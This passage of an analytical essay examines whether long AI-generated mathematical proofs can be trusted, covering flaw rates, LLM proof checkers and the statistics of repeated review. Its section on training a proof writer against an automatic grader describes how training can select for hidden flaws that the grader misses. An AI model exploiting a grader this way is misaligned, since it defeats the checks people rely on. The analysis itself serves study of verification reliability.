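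On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied, but not because its members had mastered the informal proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the Lean formalization corresponded to the problem. They published the formalization, which has about a million lines of code. As of mid-November, the 1,147 pages remained secret, and the committee said of them that "we do not claim to fully understand" the argument. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how many flaws the informal proof contains, or whether the Lean code follows the same argument. (For the Navier–Stokes proof, it apparently does not.)

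### Whether error rates are falling faster than proofs are lengthening

Better models may make fewer errors per page, but they may also write longer proofs. The practical importance of premise 1 depends on whether the average number of fatal flaws per page is falling faster than the number of pages per proof is rising.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's results give some reason for optimism about r. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the share of proofs with a logical error fell from 53% to 19%, and the estimated number of faulty steps fell by about 80%. Some of this improvement may be illusory, because an empty proof contains no logical errors. On one problem, GPT-5.2 only claimed, wrongly, that the conclusion did not follow from the premises. Gemini's share of flawed proofs fell just as far, from 54% to 20%, but its number of faulty steps rose slightly. None of these counts adjusts for how much each model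 wrote. The models all predate GPT-6, and the tasks are short logic exercises, not research problems.

The October release would be better evidence if Sutherland's expectation proved right. If experts eventually found no fatal flaw in half of the 170-page manuscripts, the chain model would imply an average of 0.69 fatal flaws per manuscript, or one in about 245 pages. At that rate, an ordinary 20-page paper would have a 92% chance of containing no fatal flaw. That compares well with what Lamport found in Bergman's reviews, although an incorrect result is not quite the same as a fatal flaw.

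But some AI proofs are already much longer than 170 pages. The Yang–Mills proof is about seven times as long as the Navier–Stokes proof. At a rate of one fatal flaw per 245 pages, it would have 4.7 fatal flaws on average and less than a 1% chance of having none. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, another post on Woit's blog, describes a rival effort by the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman. They say they also have a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, but it is tens of thousands of pages long and unchecked.

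These lengths do not show a steady trend. OpenAI's models produced the informal Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, a day after the company announced the Navier–Stokes proof, so the difference in length probably reflects the problems more than any change in the models. But people tend to give better models harder problems, which often need longer proofs. As the error rate r falls, a proof of any given length becomes less likely to contain an error, but the longest proofs that anyone attempts may remain about as likely to contain one as before. The length beyond which only mechanically checked proofs deserve full confidence would then increase, but people would still attempt proofs that exceed it.

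Confirming that the error rate had fallen far enough would also be very hard. For a 1,147-page proof to have a 99% chance of containing no fatal flaw, the model must introduce no more than about one fatal flaw in 115,000 pages. To establish such a low rate by reading, experts would have to check about 344,000 pages of similar proofs and find no fatal flaws, without having missed any. That is about twelve times the size of the whole October release, if its manuscripts average 40 pages.

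In the announcement quoted on Woit's blog, OpenAI said that, because of the work's length and complexity, it had postponed releasing the Yang–Mills proof until the Lean formalization was complete. It finished the formalization on 16 October, 37 days after its models produced the informal proof. Flyspeck, with about half as many lines of code, took eleven years.

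## How well language models check informal proofs

If people cannot read AI-written proofs fast enough, language models could read them instead. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI passed its First Proof attempts back and forth between its internal model and ChatGPT, partly to verify them. OpenAI at first believed that its solution to the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the mathematicians who had set the problem published their commentary. Premise 2 predicts failures like this one, and researchers have since tried to measure how common they are.

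### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of flawed proofs that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of sound proofs that it rejects. Each rate means little without the other, because a checker can bring either one to zero by giving every proof the same verdict.

The longer a proof is, the more chances a checker has to object to a sound step. Suppose a checker wrongly objects to one sound step in a thousand, independently of the others. Under the chain model, it rejects 63% of sound proofs with 1,000 steps, but only about 10% of those with 100 steps.

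The checker could object only when it is more certain, but then it would miss more real flaws. Suppose it gives every step a suspicion score. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for sound steps and 4 for flawed ones. The checker objects to any step that scores above a threshold, and we set the threshold so that the checker rejects 5% of sound proofs.

| Steps in the proof | Sound steps it may wrongly object to | Chance of catching a given flaw |
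|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 195 | 92% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,950 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 19,500 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 195,000 | 34% |

The checker is equally good at telling sound steps from flawed ones in every row. It catches fewer flaws in longer proofs only because there are more sound steps it must avoid flagging. Real models may also get worse at reading as the text gets longer. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this effect, known as context rot.

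A longer flawed proof may contain more flaws, which makes it easier to reject. If a checker has a 50% chance of catching each of three flaws, independently, it catches at least one of them 87.5% of the time but all three only 12.5% of the time. A checker that usually detects when a manuscript needs work can therefore still be unreliable for confirming that no more work is needed.

As with OpenAI's screening of its own results, a checker's approval is worth less when few of the proofs were sound to begin with. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many accepted proofs an expert has to read, on average, for each sound one among them:

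1 + (1 − p)A / (p(1 − R))

Suppose a checker accepts 15% of unsound proofs and rejects 5% of sound ones, and an expert reads only the proofs it accepts. If 90% of the proofs submitted to the checker are sound, the expert reads about 1.02 proofs for each sound one. This rises to about 2.4 if 10% are sound, and to nearly 17 if 1% are. The same checker could therefore be very useful for screening a careful author's work but nearly useless for screening thousands of attempts at famous open problems.

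### Competition proofs

Most tests of model graders use competition problems, whose proofs are short enough for people to mark in large numbers. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 29 models then marked the same steps. The best model, GPT-5, scored 89.7% on whole proofs, the average of the share of sound proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. This average and the harmonic mean of the same two shares imply that GPT-5 misjudged about 6% of one kind of proof and 14% of the other, but they are not enough to tell which kind had the higher error rate.

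Weaker models approved nearly everything. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 approved about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the faulty ones. One open model accepted an argument that proved an identity for a single value and then claimed it held in general.

GPT-5's results also suggest that the 63% figure for long proofs is too pessimistic. Its two error rates on single steps were about 6% and 21%. Whichever was the false-alarm rate, GPT-5 wrongly objected to at least 6% of the correct steps. The proofs averaged about nine steps, so if the false alarms had been independent, it would have rejected about 40% of the sound proofs, but it rejected at most 14%. Many of its false alarms were probably in proofs that also contained a real flaw, where they do less harm.

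These scores are a year old, and newer models do better. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, found about 90% of the faulty steps when Barkallah and colleagues ran it eight times on each proof and pooled the problems it flagged.

In other tests, models had help that would not be available for a new theorem. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave each model a correct proof and a marking scheme along with the proof it had to grade. On a sample of 200 proofs, two cheap models agreed with human graders about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But in the full set of 1,000, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that three cheap models all passed.

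High correlations with human grades can hide such mistakes. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with human marks at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. An average can be right even if the grader is too harsh on some proofs and too lenient on others, and the paper recommends keeping human verification for individual proofs. Graders may also favour the work of certain models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes dropping several small or cheap models as judges because they were inaccurate or biased in this way.

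### Research proofs

Model graders do much worse on research mathematics than on competition proofs. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers containing 109 known errors, all with corrections later announced by their authors. With the same eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of these errors, compared with about 10% in the competition proofs. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some may have pointed to real errors that the authors never announced.

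This supports premise 2, but it does not isolate the effect of length, because the papers are more advanced as well as longer, and their authors had already missed the errors once. Longer proofs are also not always harder. In the logic problems that Arkoudas and Batzoglou set, almost every model could handle one family even though its proofs were among the longest.

The most detailed comparison with expert referees uses the second round of First Proof. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organizers turned the informal February experiment into a benchmark with rules and formal grading. From the 39 submissions, Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 on which all the referees agreed. Of these, 13 had serious flaws and 3 were essentially flawless. When GPT-5.5 read each proof as a whole, it found 54% of the 24 errors the referees had identified, and about a quarter of its objections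 matched nothing the referees had found.

The model did better when it first rewrote the proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checked one module at a time, assuming that the results it cited were correct. On a competition problem, this exposed an error in a proof that had shown only that a set S cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma assumed that all the nonzero members of S had the same sign, which is false if S contains 1 and −2. The two claims are easy to confuse when they are pages apart. On the First Proof submissions, working in modules raised the share of errors found from 54% to 66% without raising the share of false alarms.

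Stricter checking can increase false rejections. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a checker on 21 proofs of First Proof problems. When asked for an overall verdict, the model caught 8 of the 10 flawed proofs. When it had to write out every step in detail and name the source of every outside fact, it caught all 10 but failed to verify 3 of the 11 sound ones. One of those three relied on a convention in its field that certain groups are always linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. The model had not learned this convention and did not accept it as an assumption. Because the test included only ten flawed proofs, the strict check's actual rate of accepting flawed proofs could still be as high as 26%.

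What counts as a gap depends on the reader, so *QEDBENCH* (2026) has models grade each university-level proof against two marking schemes. One follows the textbook definitions for the course, and the other allows steps that a specialist would find trivial.

Nie and colleagues report both error rates for OSVerify, the tool that found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints. It divides the work between two agents. One searches the proof for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces. The other takes each suspected error and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. The idea is that judging a specific accusation is easier than finding something to accuse, which fits Arkoudas and Batzoglou's finding that models recognize their own faulty steps when shown them singly. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini, with settings chosen to reject no more than 5% of sound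 proofs. (The numbers of proofs come from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.)

| Proofs | Flawed / sound | Flawed proofs accepted after a single overall judgement | Flawed proofs accepted by OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 58 / 50 | 100% | 17% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 / 37 | 34% | 14% |
| First Proof | 59 / 35 | 100% | 40% |

The figure of 100% means that the model's overall judgement rejected more than 5% of sound proofs, so staying within that limit meant accepting every proof. Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker. The newest models should do better on these proofs, but they also have to check harder ones.

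These studies include no comparable error rates for the strongest models of late 2026, only individual cases. Shurui Liu, who wrote the *Notes* and helped to develop OSVerify, describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks using Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one that affected three places, and suggested repairs. This case shows that the strongest models still miss errors, but not how often, because a developer is more likely to write up a success like this than a draft in which the tool found nothing new.

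### From a few pages to hundreds

A competition proof may take a page or two, and *Hard2Verify* divides its proofs into about nine steps each. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) says that its olympiad-style proofs do not cover research-level problems. The proofs in research benchmarks are not very long either. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the organizers of First Proof chose problems with human solutions of at most twelve pages for the third round, in October 2026.

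Suppose a 300-page manuscript contains six flaws and a model finds each with probability 66%, as GPT-5.5 did on the refereed First Proof submissions. If it finds them independently, it has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one, but it misses two on average. An author who repairs everything the model reports would still have a 92% chance of being left with a flawed proof. That risk could be higher in practice, because the 66% comes from much shorter proofs.

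### A system that writes, criticizes and revises

Checking can also happen while a model is still working on a proof. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alternates between an author and a critic, both running on GPT-5.5 Pro.

1. The author writes a proof in one file and keeps notes on ideas and failed attempts in another.
2. The critic reads the files and lists gaps, errors and missing justifications.
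3. The author revises the proof. It can also put a question to a panel of three models or ask another agent to run a computation, and it receives the answers in the next round.
4. The critic reads the new version with its earlier objections in view. Every three rounds, the system clears the critic's history so that it reads the proof afresh.
5. If a critic with a history accepts the proof, a fresh critic audits it. The system returns the proof as a solution only if the fresh critic accepts it and the author has marked it as ready.

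The loop stops if it runs out of time, money or rounds. In the second round of First Proof, referees judged ProofCouncil's solutions to six of the ten problems correct, needing at most minor revisions. A technical fault prevented it from answering a seventh. On the nine problems unaffected by the fault, GPT-5.5 Pro solved four with a single query per problem, at about $12 per problem compared with $350 for ProofCouncil. The two extra solutions cannot all be attributed to the critic, because the full system also had the panel, the computations and far more reasoning time.

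In the logs for the tenth problem, the critic that kept its history from earlier rounds accepted seven intermediate versions of a proof that the referees later judged incomplete, while fresh critics rejected all seven. After several rounds of discussing a proof, a critic may become too ready to accept its assumptions, much as an author does.

The critic also made one serious mistake in each direction. It rejected every version of the solution to the third problem, which the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. On the eighth problem, it accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim that the cited references did not support. Schmitt and colleagues later gave this proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again. The model partly identified the weak point but called for only minor revisions, and it identified the gap as serious only after it was given the human solution. The model therefore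 had difficulty both finding the flaw and judging whether it was repairable or might be fatal.

A critic of this kind is also unlikely to notice when the author has misread the problem, since both read it the same way. Mathematicians sent ProofCouncil 30 open problems and reviewed 21 of its answers. None reported a false proof of the stated problem, but two said the system had solved an easier version.

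ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems in the third round of First Proof, while GPT-6 Astra passed seven. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the scoring changed. A pass allowed minor errors, so the proofs that passed were not necessarily flawless.

### Training a writer against a grader

Developers also want to use language models to grade proofs during training. Pandit and colleagues note that experts can't audit every attempt, so teaching models to write open-ended proofs requires automatic grading. But a model rewarded whenever the grader accepts its proof can learn either to avoid flaws or to produce flaws that the grader misses.

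An invented example shows how this can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose half of a model's proofs are flawed. Nine in ten flawed proofs have a conspicuous flaw, which the grader catches 95% of the time. The rest have a hidden flaw, which the grader catches 10% of the time. The grader accepts 95% of sound proofs. After each round of training, the model writes the three kinds of proof in the same proportions as they appeared among the proofs the grader accepted in the previous round.

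| Rounds of training | Proofs that are flawed | Flawed proofs the grader catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 87% |
| 1 | 12% | 38% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% |

Training makes the model much better at first, because the grader removes most of the conspicuous flaws. The remaining flaws are mostly hidden ones, which the grader rarely catches. After two rounds, about 8% of the proofs that the grader accepts are flawed, whereas its original detection rate of 87% would suggest only about 1%. The grader has not changed, but its benchmark score no longer applies to the proofs it now checks.

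In real training, the flaws might not divide so neatly into two kinds. But there is evidence of a similar failure in systems that repeatedly write and grade proofs. Barkallah and colleagues cite work by Dang and others on the "Cognitive Well", in which a grader keeps missing the same basic mistake across a family of proposed proofs. Their remedy was to extract individual lemmas and check each in a fresh context. Choosing the best of many attempts creates the same pressure as training, since each additional attempt is another chance for the grader to miss a flaw.

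Developers can train the grader too. Nie and colleagues trained the part of OSVerify that judges suspected errors, using examples labelled as serious or not. With the false rejection rate held to 5%, OSVerify caught 90% of flawed Putnam proofs, up from 70% before the training. On First Proof problems, which were not in the training data, the share rose only from 58% to 62%. Experts would have to check a sample of a newly trained writer's proofs, including some that the grader accepted, to find out whether the grader still works against that writer.

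### Whether a good record justifies trust

In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg argue that even if a future model passed every test of proof checking that anyone could devise, its record would not provide the kind of justification that mathematics requires. A model learns from a finite set of examples, and any such set fits more than one general rule. They adapt an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined a function called quus that agrees with addition until the total exceeds some enormous number. A model that had learned quus instead of addition would pass every test with smaller totals. A model might also have learned that 2 + 2 = 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof. A long run of correct answers makes such a deviation unlikely, but Tanswell and Berg compare this to a probabilistic test that a number is prime,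 which can be extremely reliable without being a proof.

Human referees also learned from finitely many examples, so the same doubt could be raised about them. No one can prove that a colleague means addition and not quus, yet journals trust referees because they have usually been right. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such differences in meaning to be rare and easy to correct. Language models, by contrast, have already made strange and unpredictable mistakes. Their claim is therefore about language models and does not question whether anyone can know mathematics.

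This is a fair reason for caution, but it does not show that model graders are less reliable than people. Human specialists who think alike can repeat the same error, as they did with Baker's theorem. Premise 2 is about how often reviewers miss flaws, so it does not depend on whether a model's verdict counts as mathematical justification.

The objection is more useful as a warning about unfamiliar proofs. Sun's checker rejected a sound proof because it did not know that specialists treat certain groups as linear, and a similar misunderstanding could lead a model to accept a flawed one. A model's record on competition problems is good evidence of how well it will check more of them, but much weaker evidence of how well it will check a new theory with new definitions. The same is true of human referees, but mathematicians have had generations to learn where human judgement tends to fail, while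 a new model may be in use for only a few months before its successor replaces it.

Planting known flaws in proofs of the new kind would build a record faster. Pandit and colleagues avoided planted errors because such errors may not resemble the mistakes models make naturally. If planted flaws are easier to spot than natural ones, the test will overestimate how often natural ones are caught.

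## What repeated review achieves when reviewers err independently and when they do not

One reviewer of a long manuscript will probably miss something, but journals ask several referees, and a developer can run a language model on the same proof dozens of times. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that the system DeepSeekMath-V2 put each candidate proof through 64 parallel checks. If each check had an independent 50% chance of finding a given flaw, only about one flaw in 18 billion billion would escape all 64. According to Premise 3, repeated review works far less well than this.

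### Independent reviewers

Suppose a proof has λ flaws per page on average and they fall at random, so that the number of flaws in L pages follows a Poisson distribution with mean λL. Each reviewer finds each flaw with probability d, independently of the other reviewers, and the author repairs every flaw they find without adding new ones. A flaw survives k reviews with probability (1 − d)ᵏ, so the average number left is

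λL(1 − d)ᵏ.

This number also follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that no flaw is left is exp(−λL(1 − d)ᵏ). To leave at most m flaws on average, the author needs

k ≥ ln(λL/m) / −ln(1 − d)

reviews. Length appears only inside the logarithm, so it has surprisingly little effect. Assume one flaw per 50 pages (λ = 0.02), reviewers who find half the flaws (d = 0.5), and a target of at most 0.125 flaws left, which means an 88% chance of none. A 50-page proof then needs three reviews. OpenAI's 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof would start with about 23 flaws and need eight. Each doubling of the length costs one more review, and a proof of a million pages would need only 18.

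A stricter target needs only a few more reviews. Twelve would give the Yang–Mills proof a better than 99% chance of having no flaw left. Having worse reviewers increases the number more. If each found only 10% of the flaws, the original target would take 50 reviews instead of eight, which is too many for human referees but not for language models. *Odds Law* (2026) derives a similar logarithmic rule for any checker whose verdicts carry some information, again assuming independent errors.

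If real reviewers were like this, the argument from length would fail even if premises 1 and 2 were true.

### Easy flaws and hard ones

*The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading* (Tierney, 1983) criticized an earlier proofreading model that used the same formula. A reader is much more likely to notice "adn" than a reference to the wrong equation, so it makes no sense to give both the same detection rate. If the detection rate d varies from flaw to flaw, the chance that k reviewers all miss a randomly chosen flaw is the average of (1 − d)ᵏ. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least as high as the figure calculated from the average d.

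Suppose each reviewer has a 0.9 probability of finding any given flaw in one half of the flaws, and a 0.1 probability for any given flaw in the other half. The average probability is still 0.5, but repeated review works much less well than if every flaw had a 0.5 probability of being found.

| Reviews | Flaws that everyone misses if d is always 0.5 | Flaws that everyone misses if d is 0.9 for half and 0.1 for half |
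|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% |

The first reviewer finds half of the flaws, most of them easy. Nine in ten of the flaws left are hard, so the second reviewer finds only 18% of the remaining flaws. From the third review on, each reviewer finds about a tenth of what is left.

This problem can arise even when reviewers have a high average detection rate. In one of Tierney's examples, the average is 90%, so a constant rate would leave one error in 10,000 after four readings. With the variation he assumed, 22 times as many remain.

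### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software safer by running several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and taking the majority's output. They hoped that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. Two versions chosen at random both fail on a random input with probability

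E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The versions fail independently only if the variance is zero, so that every input is equally hard.

For proofs, the inputs are flaws and θ is 1 − d, the chance that a reviewer misses the flaw. In the example above, the average chance of a miss is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so the chance that two reviewers both miss a flaw is 0.5² + 0.16 = 41%. Two reviewers' errors can therefore be correlated even if the reviewers share no opinions and never talk, because one reviewer's miss is evidence that the flaw is hard to spot and that the other will miss it too.

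Small variations in difficulty between inputs can greatly reduce the benefit of majority voting. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs that fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000, with no input causing more than 10% of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. With the varying difficulty Eckhardt and Lee assumed, the vote cuts it by a factor of about 100, and reaching one failure in a billion takes 17 programs instead of five. They chose the distribution of difficulty for illustration because nobody had measured one.

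### Whether more reviews can keep up with length

If flaws vary in difficulty but reviewers have at least a 10% chance of finding any given one, the number of reviews needed still grows with the logarithm of the proof's length, though faster. The table uses the same λ and target of 0.125 flaws as before.

| Detection rates | Reviews for 50 pages | Reviews for 1,147 pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every flaw | 3 | 8 |
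| 0.9 for half, 0.1 for half | 14 | 43 |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 7 | 183 |
| 0 for 5% of flaws, 0.5 for the rest | 4 | No number is enough |

When detection rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − d)ᵏ, the chance that a flaw with detection rate d survives k reviews, is 1/(k + 1). The number of reviews needed then grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length, because reviewers hardly ever find some of the flaws. 183 reviews would still be enough to reach the target.

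The last row is different because it assumes that no reviewer can find a share b of the flaws, so an average of bλL flaws remains after any number of reviews. With b = 5%, this floor is 1.147 flaws for the Yang–Mills proof, which means a 68% chance that at least one remains. For a 50-page proof, the chance is about 5%. The floor alone exceeds the target of 0.125 flaws once a proof is longer than 125 pages.

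Premise 3 is strongest here, since the expected number of undetected flaws again grows in proportion to length. But it depends on blind spots that all the reviewers share. A false belief common to a whole field could produce one, as with the claim behind Baker's theorem. Even if every flaw can eventually be found, as that one was, an editor has to decide this year. If each reviewer has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw, there is still a 37% chance that a thousand reviewers will all miss it.

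*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar floor in cryptography. The Rabin–Miller test for prime numbers accepts a number that isn't prime with probability at most 1/4, so k runs should all accept it with probability at most 1/4ᵏ. But a cosmic ray can change one bit of the program in memory, and the program might then accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month. Error-correcting memory lowers that chance. Without it, running the test more than about 21 times achieves almost nothing, because every run uses the same damaged program.

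### What to believe after clean reviews

Suppose a reader thinks a proof has probability p of being sound and otherwise contains one flaw. Let Mₖ be the chance that k reviewers all miss that flaw, and suppose reviewers never object to sound proofs. After k reviews without an objection, Bayes' rule gives

P(sound) = p / (p + (1 − p)Mₖ).

The table starts from p = 50%.

| Clean reviews | d = 0.5 for every flaw | d = 0.9 for half, 0.1 for half | 5% invisible, d = 0.5 for the rest |
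|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88.9% | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 85.2% | 95.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |

If k reviewers find no error, the odds that the proof is sound are multiplied by 1/Mₖ, where Mₖ is the probability that all k reviewers would miss a flaw. If 5% of flaws are invisible to every reviewer, that factor can never exceed 20, however many reviewers there are. A careful author's proof that had a 90% chance of being sound before review can then reach about 99.4%, but an attempt at a famous problem that had a 1% chance can reach only about 17%.

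In the Poisson model with known λ and d, the number of flaws reviewers find carries no information about the number left. A proof in which they found ten flaws, all of which the author repaired, has the same expected number of remaining flaws as one in which they found none. In practice, nobody knows λ exactly, so a long list of errors is still a reason for suspicion.

Extra approvals can even lower confidence. Gunn and colleagues give the example of a police line-up in which, if it is fair, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree, and it starts to fall after the third. Witnesses disagree so often in a fair line-up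 that a long run of agreement is unlikely unless the line-up is biased. Gunn and colleagues cite an ancient Jewish rule that a court had to acquit a defendant whom all its judges condemned.

The same thing can happen with referees who often object to sound proofs. Suppose that referees who read properly accept 60% of sound proofs and 20% of flawed ones, and that there is a 1% chance that all of them trust the author and approve the proof without reading it. If the proof initially has a 50% chance of being sound, three unanimous approvals raise that probability to 93%, but ten raise it to only 62%. A few complaints about minor points would show that someone had read the proof. If referees almost never object to sound proofs, unanimity isn't suspicious, and confidence levels off instead of falling.

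### Majority votes and single objections

The best-known argument for combining many fallible judgements is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of choosing correctly between two options, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters err independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows (keeping the number odd to avoid ties). If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

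The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why secret ballots are not enough to make votes independent. Voters share evidence, concepts and methods, and anything that misleads one voter is likely to mislead others. Considering only cases in which all these shared influences are the same restores independence, but most voters will be wrong in those cases where the evidence is misleading. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the share of cases in which the evidence points the right way, plus half the share in which it points neither way.

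For example, suppose mathematicians judge 90% of proofs correctly with probability 0.7, but the other 10% are misleading and they judge those correctly with probability only 0.3. Each mathematician is right 66% of the time. The majority of a huge panel is right about 90% of the time, whereas Condorcet's theorem, which assumes independent errors, would predict that it is almost always right. On the misleading proofs, a large panel does worse than one mathematician. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software, including an example in which seven versions failed less often than any larger number of versions.

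Majority voting is especially bad at finding flaws, because a reviewer's chance of finding a given flaw is often below one half. Suppose five reviewers err independently, and each has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a flawed proof and a 5% chance of objecting to a sound one.

| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 5% |
| Majority of five | 16% | 0.1% |
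| Any objection from five | 83% | 23% |

Majority voting discards most of the information from the reviews, because three reviewers who miss a flaw outvote two who see it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with language models on competition proofs, majority voting made almost no difference, but rejecting a proof after any objection caught more flawed proofs as the number of checks grew.

False objections also accumulate along with real ones. Huang and colleagues' most effective method also rejects a proof after any objection, but it applies the rule to smaller and smaller parts of the proof. With GPT-5-mini and 1,000 proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs accepted from 92% to 85%. Some of that fall came from mistakes by the human graders. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that the graders had marked correct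 and the model had rejected. Ten contained critical errors that the graders had missed, six had minor errors, and the objections to the other four were nonsense. For a much weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense.

An objection to a proof is more useful than a vote because it comes with a reason that others can check. If nine reviewers accept the claim that x² = xy implies x = y and one replies "x = 0, y = 5", that counterexample disproves the claim despite the nine approvals. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that collects several independent reviews, merges duplicate criticisms and rejects the proof if there is one concrete fatal defect, however many reviewers approved.

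Systems that record only the verdict lose this advantage. *Viva La Vida* (2026) documents a run in which three models reviewed a false proof. Two gave mathematical reasons for rejecting it, while the third failed with a technical error that the software recorded as a rejection, so the stored verdicts looked unanimous. A technical failure should not count as an approval either, but a system that can't distinguish it from an objection may discard a sound proof.

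### Making reviewers miss different flaws

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended the Eckhardt–Lee model to two different methods, A and B. Both miss a random flaw with probability

(A's average chance of a miss) × (B's average chance of a miss) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same flaws and negative if one tends to catch the flaws that the other misses. With a negative covariance, the pair catches more flaws than independent reviewers would. Two reviewers who use the same method equally well cannot have a negative covariance, because their covariance is the variance in difficulty, which is never negative.

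Littlewood and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. In the analysis, 27 computer science students looked for faults by reading the code and 36 by testing the program's behaviour. In the second program, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the readers missed, and 81% of the readers missed another that only 28% of the testers missed. They used such rates to calculate the share of faults that each pairing of methods would leave undetected.

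| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A tester paired with a reader did best in both programs, even though testers alone did worse than readers alone. Only in the second program did the mixed pair do better than it would have if the two reviewers' errors were independent, and eight faults per program are too few to say how often that would happen.

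Mathematicians also have different ways to look for flaws. One reviewer can read a proof line by line while another tries each lemma on small or extreme cases, such as the three cards that refute (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ. But two referees with the same training may use the same method, both reading line by line and relying on the same false intuition. According to Littlewood and colleagues, if one has no preference between repeating one method and repeating another, it is best to divide the effort evenly among them.

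Splitting a proof into parts can also reveal different flaws. Huang and colleagues' method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping when it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks. A flaw that is hard to notice in a thousand lines may be easy to see in fifty, so splitting can raise the lowest detection rates, which matter most after many reviews. Splitting cannot correct a misconception that the reviewer applies to every part.

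When reviewers check a proof in sections, someone still has to read all of it, because some flaws can appear even when every section looks plausible. *Stellar Colosseum* lists several, such as a lemma used under the wrong assumptions, notation that changes meaning between sections, or a case that no section covers. Reviewing by section also reduces the number of times each page is checked if it replaces full reviews rather than adding to them. If eight referees each read a different eighth of the Yang–Mills proof, every page gets one review instead of eight.

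### Measuring what reviewers miss

Polya's *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976) considers how to estimate the number of errors two readers have both missed. If one reader finds *a* errors and the other finds *b*, with *c* in common, the total is about *ab*/*c*. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the number both have missed as (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)/*c*. If two referees find 12 and 10 flaws, with six in common, the estimated total is 20. They have found 16, so about four remain.

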